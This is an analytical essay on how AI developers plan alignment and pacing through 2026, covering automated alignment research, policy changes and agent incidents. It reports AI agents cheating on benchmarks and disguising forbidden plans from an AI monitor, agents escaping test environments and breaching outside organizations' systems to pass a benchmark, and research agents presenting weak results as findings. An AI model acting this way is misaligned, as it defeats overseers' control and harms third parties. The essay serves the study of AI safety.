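### A deadline before superhuman AI

Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) sets out what Anthropic, or a company like it, would have to do for superhuman AI to go well. Bowman led a safety research group at Anthropic but did not speak for the company. He wrote that nothing in the essay was a firm commitment and that most people at Anthropic would disagree with at least a few of its major points. But he drew heavily on discussions with colleagues and published with the company's permission, so the essay is better evidence of Anthropic's thinking than a private opinion.

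He divides the future into three chapters based on what the developer's best models can do. The levels in the table are AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic used in its Responsible Scaling Policy to grade how much protection a model needed.

| Chapter | Best models | Main safety tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Not yet transformative, up to early ASL-4 | Largely align early transformative AI, and build safeguards that would hold even if it tried to cause harm |
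| Making the AI systems do our homework | Early transformative AI, ASL-4 | Use automated researchers to find out how to align much more capable systems |
| Life after transformative AI | Broadly superhuman, ASL-5 | None |

Bowman thinks developers can tolerate a little misalignment in early transformative AI, because they will not trust it with the most important decisions and will probably catch any misbehaviour before it becomes a global catastrophe. But by the end of the second chapter, they need to have "fully, perfectly solved the core challenges of alignment", or to have reached some almost equally difficult goal that rules out a catastrophic loss of control. He listed no tasks for the third chapter because he hoped there would be none. He thinks that by then the company will probably have made its most important decisions and will be unlikely to recover from major errors.

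This puts the point of no return at the end of the early stage and the most dangerous systems after it. That is not quite a low estimate of p, the share of the risk that is early, because a safety level describes how dangerous a model would be without safeguards. If the automated researchers do their alignment work well, less risk could remain in the third chapter than in the second. Bowman also left open how much of the risk before superhuman AI would come from misalignment and how much from misuse.

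The second chapter might be short, since Bowman thinks superhuman systems could follow transformative AI within months or a few years. A commenter objected that the essay names no concrete research that might solve alignment perfectly in that time, and thought the few plausible candidates would probably fail. The commenter would rather build AI about as capable as the best human experts, make it trustworthy enough to defer to, and gain at least three years before anyone has to build something much more capable. The objection is serious because the checklist gives no method for its most important item. Bowman expects automated researchers to help find one, though nobody can be sure they will.

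### What people cannot leave to the automated researcher

Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* began as a document for colleagues at Anthropic. It gives his personal view, although he calls his estimate of alignment's difficulty close to the "Anthropic" one on a chart by Chris Olah. The chart's scale of difficulty runs from inventing the steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to solving "P vs. NP", a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Hubinger thinks alignment could easily be as hard as Apollo.

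He calls the hand-off "a very good plan", but gives four reasons people must still work on the hard problems themselves. Automation will be gradual, so alignment research may still need many people when the hard problems arrive. People who have never worked on those problems will not know what to build the automated researcher for, or how to tell whether it is doing well. If companies are racing, there may be too little time to leave everything to the end. And someone has to align the automated researcher, which may require solving some of the hard problems first.

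This last reason raises the question of whether AI will be able to solve the hard problems before it can hide its misalignment. Hubinger fears that AI will get better at hiding misalignment as it becomes more capable. Training a model can draw out one of many characters it has learned to imitate. A weak model can imitate a science fiction villain, which is easy to catch because it tends to state its bad intentions in its written reasoning. A stronger model could imitate what it predicts a real misaligned superintelligence would do, including hiding its intentions.

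Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog in 2025 wrote that a company relying on models with hidden aims would, at best, lose a great deal by being unable to trust its best tools. At worst, it would trust the models and they would sabotage the safety work without anyone noticing. The researchers thought the field was unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time.

Hubinger's fallback is control, which means making sabotage so difficult that even a fairly misaligned model produces useful research. He expects this to work only up to some level of ability, but it would extend the period in which people can use automated researchers. In its plan, Google DeepMind was less hopeful about getting good alignment research from a misaligned model.

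### Claude repairs ten kinds of misbehaviour

Anthropic had begun testing the idea by April 2026. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether language models could help align themselves. In the experiment, Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its supervisor, the problem OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied in 2023. Anthropic concluded in the research report that automated research is already practical for "outcome-gradable" problems, where researchers can score the result. Anthropic also reported that Claude cheated in ways the researchers had not anticipated.

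In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten known failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of telling the truth). The work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained a small model with it for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model, and the agent tried again. The agents could read each other's results and continued for up to 48 hours.

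Each benchmark score measured how far the method moved the model from its original result toward a perfect one, as a percentage of that gap. Raising a model's result from 40% to 70%, for example, would score 50%. For each failure, Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root. If a method scored 80% on two benchmarks and zero on a third, the ordinary average would be 53%, but the geometric mean would be zero. The agents therefore could not do well by fixing only the easy part of a failure.

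The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, they also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's summary says the methods did this without degrading the models' general abilities, but the full paper reports that the models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The methods still passed the check for degraded abilities because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

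For a human baseline, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods. All had at least a year's experience and had written a paper on one of the failures. They covered seven of the ten failures, and Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic gives the example of deception, where Claude closed 85% of the gap and six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%. Claude's lead over the best of those proposals was 20%, much smaller than its lead over the average.

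Anthropic and Chen and colleagues both warn against treating this as a direct comparison, since the human researchers could not test and improve their ideas. Claude's result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck helped it. In the same paper, agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. That finding is better evidence about whether AI still needs human direction.

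The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of those that cheated retested the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the AI monitor would approve it. None of the reported methods came from cheating. Anthropic thinks it caught most cases because Claude's intentions still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

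In the paper's last experiment, a small hand-off, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found training data that closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. Anthropic wrote that it might one day want Claude to align its stronger successors directly.

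These two models were close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. At the recent trend, the best models gain two points in about seven weeks. Sonnet 5 was also optimizing its score on the audit used to measure its success, while Anthropic's training presumably had other aims as well.

### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as OpenAI's chief scientist, set two goals. According to The Information, he expected AI to do research at an intern's level by September 2026, and more advanced AI research by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The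 goal for March 2028 is an "automated AI researcher".

The Superalignment team promised to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence by July 2027, using an automated researcher. The new deadline, eight months later, is for building the researcher itself. OpenAI has not set a new date for solving alignment.

The subject of the research is broader too, because OpenAI is now automating AI research in general. It wants the system to advance "deep learning and alignment", and deep learning is the method behind nearly all modern AI. OpenAI gives alignment as one of several reasons for automating research, and notes that an automated AI researcher "can also be" an automated alignment researcher.

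The difference would matter little if any good AI researcher were also a good alignment researcher, and Leike said in 2023 that the two kinds of work overlap a great deal. But someone still has to decide how much of the system's time goes to alignment. OpenAI promised the Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, even if it did not keep that promise, and the 2026 announcement includes no such promise.

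OpenAI may also want a more independent system than Leike did. He hoped that an AI doing alignment research would not need to set its own goals, which he thought would make it easier to align. Fortune (2026) describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions. OpenAI says it does "not yet know how" to safely reach aligned, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

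The new goal is weaker evidence than the old one that a company thinks alignment research done by AI can reduce late risk. A company must think so if it builds an AI system only for alignment research, but it could expect to profit from a general AI researcher even if it thought the system would never help with alignment.

### How much research the companies have handed over

Later that month, Anthropic published its own measure of automation, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), the index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At the fourth level, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At the fifth, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the sixth, it works with no human involvement.

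Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It worked at the fourth level or higher on more than 90% of the company's AI research and development. It had not reached full autonomy in any of the work Anthropic measured.

Most of this work was not about safety. In one week in July, safety received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI drove. If the figures are comparable, the share of computing that AI drove was about twice as large in safety as in the rest of research and development. One would expect this from a company that wanted AI to take over alignment research first. But Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the safety computing as monitoring, so some of it may have been used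 to watch the agents. Raj (2026), in *AI is now building AI*, reports Anthropic's warning that computing power is an imperfect measure, because safety research can take a lot of time without using many chips.

OpenAI measured how much its researchers use agents and found that by mid-August, agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI sorts the agents' work by activity, such as design, coding and analysis, so its figures do not separate alignment research from work on making models more capable.

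Both companies chose what to measure and had access to data that outsiders lack. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, examined some of Anthropic's earlier evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR doubts the answers to a survey because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. It also criticizes Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. If METR is right, the decisive period could begin while people still supervise every project.

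### High scores and rejected papers

Independent researchers have tested Claude Opus 4.8, the model that ran Anthropic's August study, on research that no benchmark can score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for chips. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

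| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reduce a known fault in a small model | Answer an open research question |
| Feedback during the work | A benchmark score for each attempt | Comments from AI reviewers |
| Final judge | Unseen benchmarks and automated audits | The people who had studied the same question |
| Result | Improvement on all ten faults | Two clear rejections |

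The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to the original authors'. They then tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, rejected them, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their model budget. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

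Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

The rejections are evidence that these agents could not yet do an automated alignment researcher's job. The reviewers easily saw that the papers were bad, so the rejections don't show that people are unable to check such a system's work. A wrong paper that convinced the reviewers would be more dangerous.

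### Why superintelligence is hard to score

People can build a benchmark only for a failure they have already noticed and know how to detect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark. They also say their results may not carry over to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise. A superintelligence's worst failure might have no benchmark, since a deceptive system would have reason to hide it until it was too late to respond.

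Even where a score exists, it could keep improving without the model becoming any safer. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike writes that once people can no longer understand what models do, much of today's alignment work will feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that when AIs do the research, their mistakes would be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

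Automation could also make models more capable faster than it makes them safer. Suppose researchers can score half of alignment work and nine tenths of capabilities work, and AI makes the scored work a hundred times faster but does not help with the rest. Alignment research would then go about twice as fast, and capabilities research about nine times as fast. Chen and colleagues raise a similar concern, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. But in 2023 Leike argued that alignment would gain more from automation because fewer people worked on it.

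Researchers can score experiments on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic's researchers argue in the April report that a general solution to this problem would let AI systems work on questions that nobody can score directly.

The suggestion depends on finding stand-ins that resemble the real problem, which has proved difficult. Anthropic made slow progress on hard-to-judge tasks in 2025, and Leike guessed that this was because the ones with known answers do not benefit from reasoning. OpenAI's team had warned in 2023 that superhuman models might differ from its stand-ins in important ways. An automated researcher could find a method that passes every test available at the early stage, and people might not learn that it fails until they have used it on a superintelligence.

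## Agent incidents, training pauses and a dropped pledge test the strategies, 2026

A developer that plans to hand alignment research to AI must be willing to slow down if its systems prove untrustworthy. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. OpenAI paused training twice, and Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. Yet in February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

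### The old promise and the new one

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last edition before the change, explains how a pause would have worked. If Anthropic could not immediately provide the stronger safeguards a model needed, it could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those fell short, it would replace a released model with a weaker one, or delete a model it could not protect from theft. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable as the one affected until it had the required security.

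The training rule mainly protected against theft, since Anthropic could resume training once its security was good enough. A separate threshold covered misalignment and applied to models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. For such a model, the company had to identify the most immediate risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. This suggests that Anthropic, like Google DeepMind, expected serious misalignment risk to begin around early transformative AI or slightly before, but it does not show when Anthropic expected the risk to peak.

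Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, makes three commitments that depend on what competitors do, and only two of them require a delay.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model or will very soon, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
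| Strong evidence shows that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A "highly capable" model is one that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields such as energy, weapons or AI itself. Anthropic's working test is whether the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

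Anthropic therefore makes no promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when companies are most likely to race. The condition about competitors' safeguards also gets harder to meet as the number of competitors grows. If Anthropic has three close competitors, and each independently has a 70% chance of showing that its safeguards are strong, there is about a 34% chance that all three will.

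The old promise to stop also had an exception. In a footnote to the 2025 edition, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. The new policy reverses the default, so Anthropic will continue unless it has good evidence that it is far ahead or that its competitors are careful.

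### Anthropic's reasons and what they reveal

Anthropic said its main reason was a collective-action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies, but the evidence was ambiguous, and American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth. One company might also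 be unable to provide some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need later. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states' top-priority operations "currently not possible".

These reasons concern how much a pause by one company would achieve, not when misalignment risk peaks. They would apply equally to a company that feared early systems and one that feared superintelligence. The change does show that Anthropic put less trust in pausing unilaterally than it had in 2023.

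The new promise is also hard for outsiders to enforce. Anthropic itself decides whether it has a significant lead and whether its competitors are safe, and it admits it will often lack the information to be sure. In return, it offers more disclosure, with a public report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some cases, outside review.

One threshold in Anthropic's new policy covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have some ability to act alone and deceive. Anthropic warns that sabotage by these systems could lead to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". In the near term, it thinks this applies mostly to systems inside AI companies, which could manipulate how developers train their successors or judge their safety. Wentworth's account of how the world ends also has an early decisive failure and a late catastrophe, but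 in Anthropic's scenario the early system causes the failure deliberately or because of a flaw in its training. Anthropic evidently takes this path seriously enough to plan for it, though it doesn't compare how likely it is with how likely the early systems are to cause a catastrophe themselves.

### Agents break out of their tests

The July incident began in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations, for which the company had reduced the models' safeguards. An internal research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI reported that the agents communicated through channels they were not supposed to use, gained internet access and entered other organizations' systems, including Hugging Face's.

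The agents do not seem to have been trying to harm Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers that would help them pass a benchmark. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. This is only partly reassuring, because Carlsmith had argued that power is useful for most objectives, and these agents sought unauthorized access for a test score.

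The behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop (2026), a cybersecurity news site, and OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act earlier, when models exploited security flaws and left their test environments.

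METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the analysis is better evidence of what the agents did that week than of how the behaviour developed.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. Amodei later said that such incidents at Anthropic and other companies were similar to OpenAI's but less severe.

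### The pauses and how they ended

OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group of users, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

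OpenAI replaced the pause with stricter containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a post from 23 October, describes moving training and evaluation to offline environments and using the company's strongest models to search for ways out. The models found several flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The company said it had found no route to the internet that an agent could trivially use while hiding from OpenAI's monitors.

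METR and Redwood, both outside reviewers, had found further weaknesses during an earlier pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents.

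Google DeepMind recognized in its plan that containment makes early systems less dangerous but does little to make them trustworthy. If OpenAI was right that the breach was partly an alignment failure, better isolation addressed only part of the problem. The pauses are weak evidence of when OpenAI expects misalignment risk to peak, because any company whose software had broken into other people's computers would have strong legal and commercial reasons to contain it.

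### Amodei asks for a slower pace

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He named his goal after *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of leading AI companies.

His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. His second was the Hugging Face incident. He thought a more capable group of agents with a similar level of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

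Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing so. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He insisted that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

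He also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people significantly or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". He thought researchers could learn much more from the models of 2026, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

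This is an argument about tractability. In the first section's terms, a had risen, and s probably had too, because researchers could now study the kind of misbehaviour they hoped to prevent in later systems. Amodei could therefore have changed his mind about slowing down without changing when he expected risk to peak. He also thought the danger had grown, so both kinds of reason contributed, but his essay doesn't show how much each mattered.

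Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. Amodei thought some forms of coordination would need government support because of competition law, but Altman wrote that companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or new legislation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace, which fits DeepMind's plan because the plan relies on having enough time between a warning and the danger it warns of.

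Governments were less receptive. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that a Chinese newspaper accused Amodei of wanting to preserve American dominance. Their response matters more than Altman's because the second and third parts of Amodei's plan depend on governments.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and especially to giving Amodei so much influence over its pace. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public. Amodei had written that coordination would give companies time without taking away their commercial advantage, an arrangement that would favor the leading company. The proposal could still be a good one even if it was insincere, and Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse.

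### Fourteen days

By November, there was more evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its researchers estimated that AI's growing role in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). On those estimates, AI alone would have raised the speed to about 1.8 times the earlier rate.

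Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports that some researchers doubted the finding. Anthropic had removed a lot of data from the public version, and its spending on computing power was growing faster than its models' capabilities. The essay also quotes Anthropic's statement to investors that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI.

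Under the February policy, the new delay conditions would apply to a model at that level. They probably wouldn't require a delay, because OpenAI was too close for Anthropic to have clear evidence of a long lead, and it would be hard to show that every competitor had strong safeguards. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July, according to a later edition's changelog, and may have changed the conditions. Either way, the slowdown it announced on 30 November was voluntary.

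In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that legislation include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also delayed its next model by about six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 employees to safety work, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

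Two weeks may slow progress by less than two weeks, because the previous model can keep doing research in the meantime. If the new model would make research k times as fast as the old one, the wait costs

14 × (1 − 1/k) days

of the new model's work. If k is 2, the cost is seven days, and if k is 1.2, it is a little over two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a far higher level of capability. With k at 2, the waits would then cost 42 days in all.

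Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the new essay, he thought slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. The two disagree about the right speed because Häggström's comparison assumes that nobody can see the edge, while Amodei thinks developers can see well enough to steer if they slow down.

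The six-week delay and the transfer of staff were a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic than the waiting period, so they are better evidence that it took the danger seriously. They do not show whether Anthropic was worried about the next model itself or about what that model might help build.

### Early danger, a useful warning or neither

People on each side of the debate can explain the incidents. The predictions in this table are inferences from what they wrote before 2026.

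| View | What it would have predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Risk peaks early | AI that is not yet superhuman acts against its developers' wishes, and hurried developers fail to stop it | Both happened, but the damage was limited |
| Progress is gradual enough to learn from | Small failures come before large ones, and developers use them to improve their safeguards | The small failures came first, but OpenAI missed several signs before the breach |
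| The danger lies in systems that outthink people, as MIRI believes | Weaker systems may misbehave, but fixing them shows little about systems that can hide their aims | People discovered the misbehaviour, and nobody tested the fixes on a superintelligence |

The incident gave some support to the case for an early peak. Agents well short of superintelligence worked together against their developer's wishes, and OpenAI had already given them the computing power and tools they needed. But people regained control, and a catastrophe would require losing it permanently. The incident may also have raised late risk as much as early risk, in which case p did not change.

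The breach alone is weak evidence about when risk will peak. Suppose someone thinks early and late peaks are equally likely, and that a breach like July's had an 80% chance if the peak is early and a 70% chance if it is late. After the breach, that person should raise their estimate of the chance of an early peak from 50% to about 53%.

The incidents are more informative about warnings. Google DeepMind's decision to postpone some work depends on w, the chance that people will see a danger early enough to act. That requires a sign to appear, someone to recognize it, and the company to respond in time. If the chances of these are 90%, 50% and 80%, w is 36%, above the 25% threshold in the earlier example. If the chance of recognizing the sign falls to 30%, w falls to about 22%, and waiting is no longer the better choice. OpenAI's missed signs are a reason to lower the estimated chance of recognizing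 a sign, and its quicker response in September is a reason to raise it again, though the second escape shows that its first repairs were incomplete.

MIRI kept campaigning for a halt after the incidents, consistent with its view that weaker systems reveal too little about stronger ones. The incidents were a weak test of that view, because MIRI would also have kept it if the agents had stayed in their test environments.

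Amodei's essays give the best clue to when Anthropic's chief executive expected the risk to peak. In September, he wrote that the damage from misaligned agents would keep increasing after the first 6 to 12 months if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards. He was forecasting rising danger rather than a peak in the next few systems. In November, he described the present as "this most treacherous stretch of the journey", when AI was surpassing people in one field after another. This could mean that the most accidents would happen during this period, or that mistakes made during it would cause accidents later. The first reading suggests an early peak, but his concern about self-improvement fits the second at least as well.

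### Whether the alarm has sounded

In 2023, Anthropic promised to sound the alarm if it found itself in the pessimistic scenario, where safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe. According to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that has not happened. He wrote in November that he believed developers could build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

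Amodei's call for a slowdown is closer to the 2023 essay's "near-pessimistic" scenario, though he rejected the halt that scenario might require. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Mowshowitz is right, Amodei has not met the standard his company set in 2023, that people should allow for the bad scenarios until they have sufficient evidence against them.

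Anthropic raised the alarm after failures that outsiders could see. Those failures are a good reason to slow down in almost any scenario, but the worst scenario Anthropic described might produce no such visible warning.

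## What the choices show once other explanations are counted

By autumn 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted AI to advance more slowly, while MIRI still wanted it to stop. Unlike the three companies, MIRI has no frontier models to study, no customers and no shareholders. Any of these differences might explain its strategy, and so might a different view of when misalignment risk will peak.

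### Published comparisons

Shah and colleagues thought Google DeepMind's 2025 plan most resembled Anthropic's 2023 essay, but with significantly more emphasis on robust training (which tries to make a model behave well in new situations), monitoring and security. They described OpenAI as focused on automating alignment research. They agreed that developers should do this when they can, but saw it as a way to speed up the research rather than "the primary aim to which we should aspire".

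Monitoring and security limit what a misaligned model can do, so the extra emphasis on them suggests that DeepMind's researchers worried somewhat more about early systems than Anthropic had in 2023. But the comparison relied on old documents, so it doesn't reliably show how the companies differed in 2025. The OpenAI plan it cites dates from 2022, and OpenAI had closed the Superalignment team eleven months before DeepMind published. The disagreement over automation may also be smaller than it looks, since Albanie expected DeepMind's plan to become a plan for automating safety research if progress accelerated.

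The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compares their strategies. The July 2025 edition of its *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* called DeepMind's plan a bet on defence in depth, and noted that it left out superintelligence and strong recursive self-improvement. In November, the institute reported that it had found no explicit DeepMind strategy for keeping AGI aligned or under control. Both findings can be true, because Shah and colleagues had presented the plan as a research agenda with many open problems. *All the labs' AI safety plans*, a post about the companies' 2025 safety frameworks, compares procedures, such as which committee reviews a model that has reached a dangerous threshold.

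Nobody seems to have published a comparison that infers when each organization expects risk to peak, so there is no published criticism of one either. The last row of this table is an inference.

| | MIRI | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated danger | Superintelligence causes human extinction | Alignment may be easy, hard or impossible, and the worst problems may appear only in very powerful systems | Superintelligence could cause extinction, and each new model brings its own risks | AI at the level of top experts could cause severe harm, and superintelligence may add new risks |
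| Capability level the work targets | Superintelligence at first, then a halt before AI can automate AI research | Current models, and automated researchers that could align their successors | A roughly human-level alignment researcher in 2023, and each next model by 2025 | The best 1% of skilled adults and moderately beyond |
| Where staff or compute went | Theory and software until 2020, mostly outreach and governance by 2026 | About 6% of research computing power to safety in one week of July 2026 | Far less computing power for Superalignment than the company had promised, according to unnamed sources | No public breakdown found |
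| What changed the strategy | Its research failed and the public began to listen | Competition, ambiguous test results, faster AI progress and the incidents of 2026 | The team's leaders left, products competed for chips, and agents broke out of tests | No large change so far, though it has revised its thresholds and rules for internal use |
| Most that can be inferred about the peak | Probably late | Serious danger begins around human level and may rise afterwards | It took late danger seriously, but the peak is unclear | Severe risk may begin with AI that speeds up research, but the peak is unclear |

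### What the threshold model adds

In the first section's model, early work is the better choice when p, the early share of the risk, is above b/(a + b), where a and b are the fractions of early and late risk that a unit of work on each removes. If early work also removes a fraction s of late risk, it is the better choice when

p·a + (1 − p)·s > (1 − p)·b

As long as s is smaller than b, this rearranges to

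p > (b − s)/(a + b − s)

If a is 4% and b is 1%, the threshold for p is 20% when s is zero, about 11% when s is 0.5% and about 2% when s is 0.9%. When s is above 1%, early work is better at any value of p.

All three companies have considered using early systems to help align later ones, so they presumably think s is fairly large. OpenAI's 2023 plan is the extreme case, with a large s and a b near zero. DeepMind's choice of which dangers to postpone doesn't depend on p. A company could have made any of these choices while believing that nearly all the danger comes from superintelligence.

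MIRI's choice reveals more because Soares thought s was close to zero. If he was right, an organization that prefers theory about superintelligence to work on early systems must put p below b/(a + b). This is only an upper limit, and a loose one if b is much larger than a.

A company would give better evidence of expecting an early peak if it spent heavily on work that protects people from early systems but does little to align later ones. The clearest example of such work is the control of misaligned models. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, none of them mainly about control. These papers give no sign of a large investment in control, though the companies may have done such work without publishing it. Control has since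 become part of DeepMind's plan and of Hubinger's proposals at Anthropic.

### Tractability and skill

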